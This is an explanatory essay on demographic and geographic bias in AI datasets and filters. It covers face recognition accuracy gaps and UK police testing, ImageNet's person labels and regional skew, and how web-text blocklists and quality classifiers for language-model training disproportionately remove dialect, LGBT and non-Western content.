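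Better accuracy has not reliably closed the gaps between groups. The share of correct matches that the best system missed in NIST's verification test fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. Over several versions of their systems, some leading developers also narrowed the gaps considerably, but others did not, and a few widened them. But in NIST's first large study of the subject, published in 2019, the search systems with the smallest gaps were also among the most accurate, so a developer does not have to give up accuracy to treat groups more equally.

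### Where the developer comes from

Some of the best evidence about training data comes from comparing systems developed in different countries. In 2011, researchers found that Western systems did better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while East Asian systems did the reverse. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found that most systems had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but that some developed in China had low ones.

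This is hard to explain if East Asian faces are simply harder to tell apart. The most likely reason is that developers train on the faces they can easily get, which are mostly local. But NIST tests each system without seeing its training data. A Chinese company's staff and customers would also notice mistakes on Chinese faces sooner, so the company might fix them regardless of what was in the original dataset.

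Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ partly to see whether the pattern held for guessing gender. Their test could not really settle the question because none of the six parliaments was in Asia.

### Police searches in Britain

British police run around 25,000 face searches a month on about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). On 4 December 2025, the government published an independent test of the software police were using, which the German company Cognitec had made. The Court of Appeal had already faulted South Wales Police in the 2020 Bridges case for not checking whether its face recognition was biased.

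The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, in which the laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search roughly 180,000 police custody photos. The custody photos were divided equally between Asian, Black and white people, and between men and women. The database included the volunteer in some searches but not in others, so the laboratory could count both missed and false matches.

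With no cutoff, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but it also returns somebody when the right person isn't there. The first three columns of figures below give the share of searches where the right person wasn't there that produced at least one false match at different cutoffs. The last column gives the share of correct matches that the software missed at the strictest cutoff, 0.9, where it made no false matches.

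| Person in the photo | False match, cutoff 0.8 | False match, cutoff 0.75 | False match, cutoff 0.7 | Correct match missed, cutoff 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| White women | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 3.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% | 17.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% | 9.9% |

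At a cutoff of 0.8, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The figure for Black people is an average of very different rates for women and men. The Home Office says that at the setting police used, the software found more than 99% of the people who were in the database. In this test, that detection rate corresponds to a cutoff of about 0.8 or lower.

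The people at risk from a false match are those in the database who resemble the person in the photo, usually members of the same group. Someone police once photographed in custody could become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. Officers have to check the matches themselves and look for other evidence, which catches some mistakes, but the laboratory did not test how many.

Raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.85 cut the overall rate of false matches from 2.7% to 0.2%, while the share of correct matches found fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces successfully argued against a measure that addressed the bias, complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects. In police use, a stricter cutoff may miss more real suspects than these figures suggest, because the volunteers'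 photos were mostly sharp and grainy pictures from security cameras get lower scores.

Who the police search for also affects who is falsely matched. The laboratory calculated who would be the top false match, at a cutoff of 0.7, if the people in the search photos had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as the people police arrest. White men would be 29% of the top false matches, up from 4% when police searched for every group equally often. They would still be under-represented, because they were about 69% of the arrests. Black women were 1% of the arrests but would be 9% of the top false matches. The real database contains a different mix of people from the test database, so the actual shares will differ.

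Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The data protection regulator heard about it more than a year later. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular contact. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were also using version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was current, and that Cognitec says its later versions are much less biased.

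The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, which it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. It has also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches, including whether the bias has affected anyone.

### Finding more diverse faces

If a system does badly on dark-skinned faces, the obvious fix is to collect more data on them. In 2019, workers from the staffing firm Randstad, a Google contractor, tried to do this for the Pixel 4 phone's face unlock feature by offering people $5 gift cards in return for a scan of their face.

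Former workers told the New York Daily News that they were instructed to look for people with darker skin, including homeless people and students who might be tempted by $5. One said that homeless people were "the least likely to say anything to the media". Workers also described passing the face scan off as a "selfie game" and pressing people to sign a consent form without reading it, according to the same report, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019) quotes. The teams approached homeless people in Atlanta, students, and people attending the BET Awards in Los Angeles, according to Vice's *Google is investigating why it trained facial recognition on dark-skinned homeless people*.

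It's not clear how much Google knew. The workers said Google managers had directed them to find people with darker skin. But The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* reports that, according to one of the same anonymous sources, no Google manager was present when Randstad gave the order to focus on Black homeless people. The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4's facial recognition* (2019) reports that Google's executives wrote that they wanted a feature that worked "across different skin tones and face shapes", and that the company suspended the programme.

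The aim was reasonable, since a phone that doesn't recognise its owner is a worse product, and one that unlocks for strangers is insecure. But if the workers' accounts are right, people who signed after hearing that it was a game had not agreed to what was happening. A count of skin tones in the finished dataset would have looked better, but it would not have shown how people were persuaded to sign.

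Even when a dataset has equal numbers of faces from each group, the pictures can differ in other ways. BUPT-Balancedface has the same number of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in their pictures. That difference could itself make a model work better for some groups than for others.

### Paying people and asking them first

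Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025. It has more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions. Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reports that participants received information about the project and its possible risks before agreeing to take part. They were also paid, unlike almost all of the celebrities and Yahoo News subjects.

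FHIBE can also help testers work out why a system fails. According to Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, they can examine factors such as the camera, the lighting and the distance from the subject, as well as facts about the person. Buolamwini and Gebru had to use portraits from one country to separate the effects of skin type and photo quality.

But FHIBE is a test set, and MS-Celeb-1M has about 1,000 times as many images. A company could use FHIBE to find out that its system fails Black women, but it would need many more faces to retrain the system. Paying and informing people on that scale would cost far more than scraping the web, so a well-made test set does not by itself change how companies get their training data.

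Official testers also use photographs of people who had little choice about being included. The British laboratory's 401 volunteers gave informed consent, but the database it searched contained police custody photographs of about 116,000 other people.

### When better accuracy means more surveillance

Some people object to making face recognition work better on dark-skinned people, because police and governments may use it against them. Buolamwini and Gebru themselves mention an earlier investigation, which found that American police were more likely to stop African Americans and to run face searches on them. The Chinese government has used face recognition extensively to monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. A more accurate system would make that surveillance more effective.

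The objection is weakest for phones and passport gates, where people want the system to recognise them. It is harder to answer for police searches. A better system makes fewer false matches, which protects innocent people. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, most of them of Black people. One man, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after a search based on a grainy picture of a partly hidden face. But a better system also finds more of the people police are looking for, and if police look mainly for members of one group, most of the additional people found will belong to that group.

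More accurate facial recognition can produce more false matches in total if it leads police to search more often. Suppose a police force makes 10,000 searches a year and one in 1,000 leads to a false match, which makes ten. If better software halves the error rate and the force responds by making 100,000 searches, there will be 50 false matches a year.

Where an organisation puts its cameras also affects who gets wrongly flagged. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in neighbourhoods where most people were not white. Its staff confronted innocent customers because of bad matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Even if the software had made mistakes equally often for everyone, most of the people it wrongly flagged would still have come from those neighbourhoods.

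A system can also be better at recognising the group that people worry about. Essex Police (2026) reported on two studies of live face recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. Both found that it identified Black men on the list more successfully than any other group, though only one found the difference statistically significant. Even if the system made no false matches, a wanted Black man would then be more likely to be caught than a white man on the same list.

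## People and places in ImageNet

ImageNet's curators wanted labelled pictures of nearly everything, including kinds of people, so they needed a list of words to use as labels. They took the list from a dictionary database, and some photos of strangers were labelled "loser" or "snob". Most of the pictures came from the United States and Europe, and models trained on them recognised American grooms more reliably than Indian ones.

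### From dictionary to dataset

Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University started WordNet, a database of English words, in 1985. It groups nouns with the same meaning into one entry and arranges the entries from general to specific, so "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". In *ImageNet* (2009), Deng, Dong and colleagues set out to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun entries with 500 to 1,000 pictures each.

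A program sent each entry's words to several image search engines. It also tried longer phrases, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that a picture's label was the entry whose search had found it. Search engines relied mostly on captions and tags at the time, and only about 10% of their results were right.

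The ImageNet team paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check candidate pictures. Each worker saw a word, its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a page of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched the word. If enough workers agreed on a picture, it went into the dataset. ImageNet grew to about 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories. Of these, 2,832 were categories of people, which contained about 8% of the pictures.

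### How "loser" got past the workers

The ImageNet team made the questionable decision to treat almost any noun in the dictionary as a suitable label for a photo. Dictionaries include insults, as they should, because people use them. In 2009 the team removed entries whose definitions contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many insults had no such warning.

The search engines also introduced bias by favouring the most distinctive pictures. For "Bahamian", they returned mainly people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

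About 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled the pictures, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The team only asked them whether a picture fitted the word, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that they couldn't choose a different label. A "no" removed one picture but left the category in place. Such a varied group might have objected to many of the categories, but the task gave them no way to answer that a word described something nobody can see in a photo, or that nobody should use it for a stranger.

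Workers were unlikely to empty a category by rejecting every picture in it, because there were so many candidates. Suppose a search finds 10,000 photos for "kleptomaniac", and each worker clicks on any given photo 20% of the time, more or less at random. If a photo needs three clicks out of three, about 80 photos get in. Requiring five out of five would still let in about three. Real workers may have clicked more often, since people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a particular thing.

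The team required more agreement for harder categories. It had at least ten workers vote on a sample of pictures from each category, and used the results to estimate how far it could trust a smaller number of votes. Two yeses and no noes meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Votes can be evidence of a cat's breed because the breed is a matter of fact, but if ten workers agree that someone looks like a snob, they have only shown that they share an idea of what snobs look like. Deng and colleagues reported that 99.7% of the labels they checked were correct, but they had checked only mammals and vehicles.

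According to slides by Li (2010), *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, the team later planned to let workers report a category as impossible to picture. That might have caught "kleptomaniac", but it would not have caught insults that are easy to picture.

### Crawford and Paglen's critique

In *Excavating AI* (2019), the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen described the person categories. They found a child in sunglasses labeled "failure, loser", a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labeled "snob", and a young woman on a beach towel labeled "kleptomaniac". There were also separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank.

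They also trained a model on only the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where anyone could upload a photo and get a label. Social media users reported that it labeled them with racist slurs, according to The Art Newspaper (2019).

Crawford and Paglen argue that neither deleting the offensive words nor balancing the skin tones would solve the problem, because there is no neutral way to sort pictures of people. They are right that somebody always has to choose the categories, but some choices are much better than others. It's hard to think of a good use for the label "loser", for example, while "swimmer" could help a safety system at a pool.

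### What the ImageNet team removed

The ImageNet team had begun its own review in 2018 and disabled most downloads in January 2019, months before the essay appeared. For *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), twelve graduate students judged the person categories themselves rather than the pictures. They were told to reject anything doubtful, and they marked 1,593 of the 2,832 categories as unsafe. Some were slurs, while others, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", were harmless words that could still cause offence if a program applied them to a stranger's photo. The unsafe categories held 600,040 pictures. The students, all from one department, were a much less varied group than the original workers, but they caught the problem because they were asked a different question.

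The team then asked online workers to rate how easily they could picture each of the remaining 1,239 categories, on a scale from 1 to 5. It set aside the 1,081 that averaged below 4, including "hobbyist" (1.20) and "bookworm" (3.77), and kept the other 158. The ratings were a rough guide, since "daughter" got a perfect 5 even though a daughter looks like any other girl or woman.

A model's accuracy would have been a worse guide to which categories are easy to picture, because a model can learn a label well even when the pictures don't show what the word means. Yang and colleagues trained a model on 143 of the safe categories, and it was right 63.8% of the time on those that were easy to picture and 53.0% on the rest. But it scored 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because the search engines had returned many pictures of old artefacts.

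Among the 139 remaining categories with at least 100 pictures, an average of 6.2% of the skin-colour labels were "dark". The share was far higher for rappers (66.4%) and basketball players (34.5%). It was also high for "first lady", because most of those pictures showed Michelle Obama.

Yang and colleagues proposed a tool that would balance a category by leaving out pictures of over-represented groups. This can discard most of the data. Suppose a category has 1,000 photos, of which 740 show people with light skin, 200 medium and 60 dark. The tool would hold back a tenth of the smallest group, so that users couldn't work out how the team had classified each person, and then cut the other groups to the same size. That leaves 54 photos of each group, or 162 in total. Balancing skin colour and gender at once would often leave too few photos to use. The tool also can't supply pictures that the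 search engines never found, such as beekeepers without bees.

According to ImageNet (2021), the team eventually removed 2,702 person categories, leaving 130. The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

### How much the person categories mattered

Most researchers had never used these categories. When they say "ImageNet", they usually mean a benchmark of 1,000 categories that the team chose for an annual competition. Only three of those are kinds of people: scuba diver, groom and baseball player. A model trained on the benchmark can't label anyone a loser, because "loser" isn't one of its categories. ImageNet Roulette could apply that label only because Crawford and Paglen had deliberately trained it on the other categories. They acknowledge that ImageNet was typically used for recognising objects, and ImageNet's creators made the same point to Wired (2019).

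In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) accuses Crawford and Paglen of making serious errors about training sets and of contradicting themselves about consent to the use of people's faces. Their essay objects to taking people's photos without their knowledge, but it accompanied an exhibition of pictures from such datasets. Lyons helped create one of the other datasets they criticise, so he has a stake in the argument.

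These objections weaken the claim that the labels did widespread harm through ImageNet itself, but other datasets also took their labels from WordNet. *Large image datasets* (2020) found racial slurs among the labels of one of them, 80 Million Tiny Images, and its creators withdrew it after the audit, as *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) recounts. The ImageNet benchmark also contains many more people than its three person categories suggest, because people appear in pictures of pets, sports and household objects. The ImageNet team blurred 562,000 faces in the benchmark, according to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*.

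The pictures of grooms, one of the three person categories in the benchmark, showed mostly one kind of wedding, which was another problem that a list of offensive words would not have revealed.

### Where the pictures came from

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) estimated that 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, which has only 4% of the world's population. China supplied 1% and India 2.1%, although together they have about 36% of the population. Relative to population, the United States had roughly 130 times as many pictures as China and India combined. The researchers could work out the country of origin for only some of the pictures, and these may not be typical, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance. Open Images, a Google dataset, had a similar skew, with 32% of its locatable pictures from the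 United States.

To test the effect, the researchers asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find online pictures of grooms from their own communities. A model trained on ImageNet often labelled these grooms "chain mail", a type of armour. Other software has labelled an American bride in white "bride" and "wedding", but a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume".

Shankar and colleagues checked which parts of the pictures had influenced the model most, and in every case they looked at, it was the face. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for the chain mail, that the model mistook the groom's clothes for armour. They don't explain why the face mattered most, but the model may have learned to associate grooms with a certain kind of face.

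### Soap, spices and refrigerators

Household objects vary between countries too. The Dollar Street project sent photographers into homes around the world to record everyday things along with each family's income. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested six recognition systems, including those of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, on the project's photos from 264 homes in 54 countries. They counted a system as correct on a photo if any of its first five guesses was right.

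Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500. It was also about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems identified soap in a Nepalese home as food. For soap in a British home, their guesses included "sink", "faucet" and "soap dispenser".

DeVries and colleagues blame the mix of countries the pictures come from and the practice of starting from English words. Flickr searches for the same thing in English and Hindi return visibly different pictures, and some objects have no English name. ImageNet's translated searches were meant to add variety, but China supplied only about 1% of the pictures even though Chinese was one of the four languages.

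Some of the measured gap comes from the test's labels. Dollar Street filed its photos under a fixed list of topics, so "refrigerator" could include a clay pot that keeps food cool. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that about 38% of the labels did not match the object in the picture. One photo from Malawi was labeled "toothpaste" but showed charcoal, which some people use to clean their teeth, so a model that correctly answered "charcoal" would have been marked wrong. The 38% is approximate because the researchers used AI models to name most of the objects, and those models may also do worse on photos from poor homes.

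Nwatu and colleagues then described each object by its use, so that a bed and a straw mat were both something to sleep on. This narrowed the gap between rich and poor homes by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP, the model behind two of the nudity filters that Leu and colleagues tested. Nwatu and colleagues also searched the category lists of popular datasets for 100 of the rarer objects, such as calabashes and earthen pots, and found only eight in ImageNet's benchmark. More photos from Malawi would not teach a model to recognise an earthen pot if the pots could only be labelled "refrigerator".

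### Whether newer models still have the gap

Recent models still do worse on pictures from poor homes. *DINOv3* (2025) gives scores for three of Meta's image models on photos grouped by household income and by region.

| Model | Low income | High income | Gap | Africa | Europe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 15.7 |
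| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 14.0 |

The gaps in scores have shrunk, but whether that counts as progress towards equality depends on the measure. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, SEERv2 made 3.0 times as many mistakes on low-income homes as on high-income ones. DINOv3 made fewer mistakes on both, but the ratio rose to 3.3 because mistakes fell by a larger proportion on high-income homes.

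*STAMP* (2026), which tests a way of predicting how models will perform on unfamiliar pictures, compared many models and found that better ones gained more accuracy on high-income homes than on low-income ones. This suggests that the gap is growing in absolute terms. The 1,600 photos came from homes with incomes of $210 to $1,841 a month, so they left out the poorest and richest. Meta's models may show a different pattern because they already score about 90 on high-income homes and have little room to improve there. Neither result suggests that better models will close the gap by themselves.

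Image generators have a related problem. *GeoDiv* (2026) used AI models to judge four generators' pictures of ten subjects, such as houses and cars, in 16 countries. The generators consistently made India, Nigeria and Colombia look poor and badly maintained, and newer generators produced less variety. The training data is a plausible cause, since *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found large differences between regions in the captions of three datasets that developers use for such models, including a version of the web-scraped LAION.

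*Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026), however, found that a video generator depicted tourist attractions about equally well across continents, with average scores of 3.00 for Africa and 3.02 for Europe. But the test included only eight African attractions, compared with 249 European ones, and it counted scores less than a full point apart as equal. Famous attractions are also an easy case, because tourists post pictures of them all over the world, while few people post pictures of everyday items such as soap.

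Collecting more pictures from the web seems to help models recognize objects in poor homes, but only if developers don't filter out the useful pictures. In one set of runs in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), filtering the training data with CLIP lowered the average error on Western classification tests from 20.4% to 19.5% but raised the error on Dollar Street from 61.0% to 67.1%.

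## Filters that choose web pages for training

Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read. C4, the collection of English web pages behind the language model T5, contains about 156 billion tokens (here, words and punctuation marks). Reading it at 250 tokens a minute, day and night, would take about 1,200 years. Newer collections are much bigger. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) counted 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. Spending one second on each would take a curator almost 1,000 years.

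Curators write rules and let a program apply them. A blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word. A language detector removes pages that don't look enough like the language the curators want, such as English. A quality filter is a model that scores each page by how closely it resembles text the curators consider good.

People still check filters by looking at samples. For *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers inspected the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples for each filter. That can catch a broken filter, but it doesn't cover the pages near the cutoff, where the decisions are hard.

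### Making C4, step by step

C4's makers published their filtering rules, so *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) could examine what those rules removed. Each of the main steps depended on someone's decision.

| Step | Rule | What somebody decided |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Start from the April 2019 copy of the web by Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes such copies | That a web crawl is a good source, and which month to use |
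| Language | Keep a page if a detector is at least 99% sure it is English | Which language, which detector and how sure |
| Lines | Drop lines that have fewer than three words or no closing punctuation | That useful writing comes in punctuated sentences |
| Pages | Drop pages with fewer than five sentences or with "lorem ipsum" dummy text | That very short pages are worth little |
| Blocklist | Drop any page with a word from a list of "bad" words | Whose list to use, and that one word is enough |

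The cleaning rules other than the blocklist cut the initial 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million, and the blocklist then cut those to 365 million.

The 30 million pages that the blocklist removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, and a single use removes the whole page.

The list's creators originally wrote it to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words while people typed. A list for that purpose can be too strict without doing much harm, because a missing suggestion barely affects the user. Other curators have borrowed lists too. The adult-content filter in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) is based on a list of about 3.7 million entries that schools usually use to restrict internet access. Fabrice Prigent updates that list two or three times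 a week.

### What the blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by their vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics.

The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was material the curators wanted to remove, but the rule was crude because it also removed many pages it should have kept.

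The differences by dialect were larger. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in the English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of pages in the English associated with White Americans. African American English has its own consistent grammar, in which "he running" can mean "he is running".

These figures depend on a model, trained on tweets, that estimates a page's dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 pages that the model had assigned to that dialect. The speakers recognised features of the dialect in 45% of the pages the model had labelled with 50 to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those it had labelled with more than 90% confidence. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne. The 42% therefore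 includes a lot of text that isn't in African American English, and the true loss could be higher or lower.

The blocklist also can't be the main reason that C4 has so little African American English. Deas and colleagues found that pages in this dialect made up 0.11% of the collection without the blocklist and 0.07% with it. The rest of the shortage comes from earlier steps, including which websites Common Crawl copied. Deas and colleagues also think the sources may matter more than the filters. Most of the newer filters they tested gave transcripts of everyday conversation better scores than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online.

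### How a quality filter learns what is good

OpenAI needed a quality filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, because about 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. They gave a model two piles of text. The "high quality" pile contained Wikipedia articles, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to in popular posts. The other pile was a random sample of Common Crawl. The model learned to tell them apart, using this formula:

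probability of "high quality" = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each x records how often a word or short phrase occurs in the document, each w is a weight that training adjusts, and b is a starting value. Phrases typical of the first pile tend to get positive weights.

Each text's label recorded only which collection it came from, and nobody rated individual pages. Clarifai's labels similarly followed from where the company had found its images. The rebuilt filter identified the correct collection 91.7% of the time, which measures how well it recognises Wikipedia, books and links popular on Reddit.

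Those sources are less varied than they appear. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. The biggest suppliers were mostly British and American news organisations. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men.

OpenAI's filter reduced a low-scoring page's chance of selection but did not rule it out. The filter and the removal of duplicates still shrank 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3% of the original size.

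### The school newspaper test

Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools to find out whose writing the filter rated highly. The articles were similar in kind but came from very different places, and the researchers could match each school to census data.

Bigger schools and schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each factor had a small effect when the researchers held the others constant, but the effects add up. Doubling local home values raised a school's average score by one percentage point, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. By these estimates, a school in an entirely urban area where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000 would score about 13 points higher than one in an entirely rural area where 15% have degrees and homes cost $100,000.

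The measured factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on money.

The students' topics mattered far more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored five points lower. The link with wealth may come partly from subject and style, if students in richer areas write more like professional journalists. Even so, the students whose articles score badly are disproportionately from poorer places.

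A curator might accept this if the filter found better writing by some other standard. Gururangan and colleagues tested it against several. The filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. For essays from an English exam, the question mattered much more to the score than the examiner's grade did, and essays about advertising scored highest by a wide margin. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry often scored lower than fan fiction.

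### Whose websites get through

School newspapers are an unusual kind of writing, so Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary websites in *AboutMe*. They found 10.3 million sites with an "about" page, where people or organisations describe themselves, and took another page from each site. They ran those pages through ten filters and, for most of the filters, looked at which pages a curator would lose by dropping the lowest-scoring 10%.

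A filter modelled on GPT-3's would drop 33% of the pages by people who called themselves home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. A filter trained to recognise Wikipedia would drop 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma". If the curator instead kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, the Wikipedia filter would keep 33% of sopranos' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs tended to score lower, although the relationship was weak.

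The filters generally favoured individuals over organisations, though the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's scores and the size of its economy.

Filters removed pages from Asia more often than subject matter could fully explain. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed another test for English. Detectors sometimes mistake English for another language when it contains many foreign names. Other pages mix languages or repeat the same text in two, and a curator who keeps only single-language pages loses the English on them too.

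### Pictures that match their captions

Collections of images with captions need a different kind of filter, because the text on a website often has little to do with the picture beside it. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined the one used by DataComp, a research project that tests ways of choosing image data. It relies on CLIP, which turns a picture into one list of numbers, a, and its caption into another, b. The filter measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

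similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

DataComp's curators kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity because that cutoff gave good results on tests such as ImageNet. Hong and colleagues repeated this with 12.8 million pairs.

Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" were much less likely to pass the filter than captions with other identity words. The filter has no list of bad words and was not built to detect offence, so removing abuse does not fully explain the loss. English captions passed 48% of the time, more than those in any other common language, as expected given that CLIP's makers trained it on English captions.

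The filter also widened an existing gap between men and women. In a sample of about 11,000 pictures with a single face, Amazon's face-analysis software identified 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Only about 29% of the pictures of men and 25% of the pictures of women passed. But among children and teenagers, girls passed more often than boys. Pictures of people CLIP classified as Black passed most often, and pictures of people it classified as Asian passed least often.

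Software estimated all of these characteristics, and face-analysis software makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. Hong and colleagues also can't tell whether the people in the pictures caused the differences. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions.

### Newer filters, familiar preferences

Many curators now use a language model to judge the quality of web pages. For FineWeb-Edu, a popular 2024 collection, curators wrote criteria for how educational a page is and had Meta's Llama 3 rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5. Running Llama on the whole web would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to copy its ratings, and they usually keep pages that it scores at least 3. Their judgment therefore affects the choice of any particular page indirectly, through two models.

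Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three filters, 5 to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. They also asked people to rate 100 pages using the written criteria, and these ratings averaged 0.77 points below Llama's. They had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

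Filters that select for encyclopedic style disproportionately remove writing in dialect. Deas and colleagues tested 16 recent filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with White Americans. Their dialect tool classified about one page in 3,300 of FineWeb as African American English, but only about one in 110,000 of FineWeb-Edu. Educational collections leave out casual writing partly by design, but this becomes a problem when developers use them to train a chatbot whose users write casually.

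*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters, including C4's old blocklist, on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who aren't transgender. A list of slurs showed the opposite pattern, at 3.5% and 5.7%, because it contained no slurs against transgender people. It therefore left in transgender people's own writing but would also let through some abuse of them.

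Filtered web data still covers the world's languages very unevenly. Al Ghussin and colleagues could link about a quarter of FineWeb's documents to countries using their web addresses. They found 1.33 billion English documents linked to Britain and 546 Chichewa documents linked to Malawi, where Chichewa is a main language. In a third of the language-country pairs they studied closely, more than half the documents came from a single website. Some of those sites are probably machine-translated junk.

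This audit covers only what remained in the collections, so it can't separate what the filters removed from what nobody had put online. An earlier version seemed to show that the Caribbean was missing, but the researchers had used a sample with only about a fiftieth of the English documents, and the gap disappeared when they counted everything.

### The case for filtering

The unfiltered web is not a fair sample of humanity. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a small, active group of users, disproportionately from rich, Western countries, writes most of the raw web's text, and that the raw web contains a great deal of hate speech and pornography. Much of the rest is privacy notices, computer code and other text that teaches a model little.

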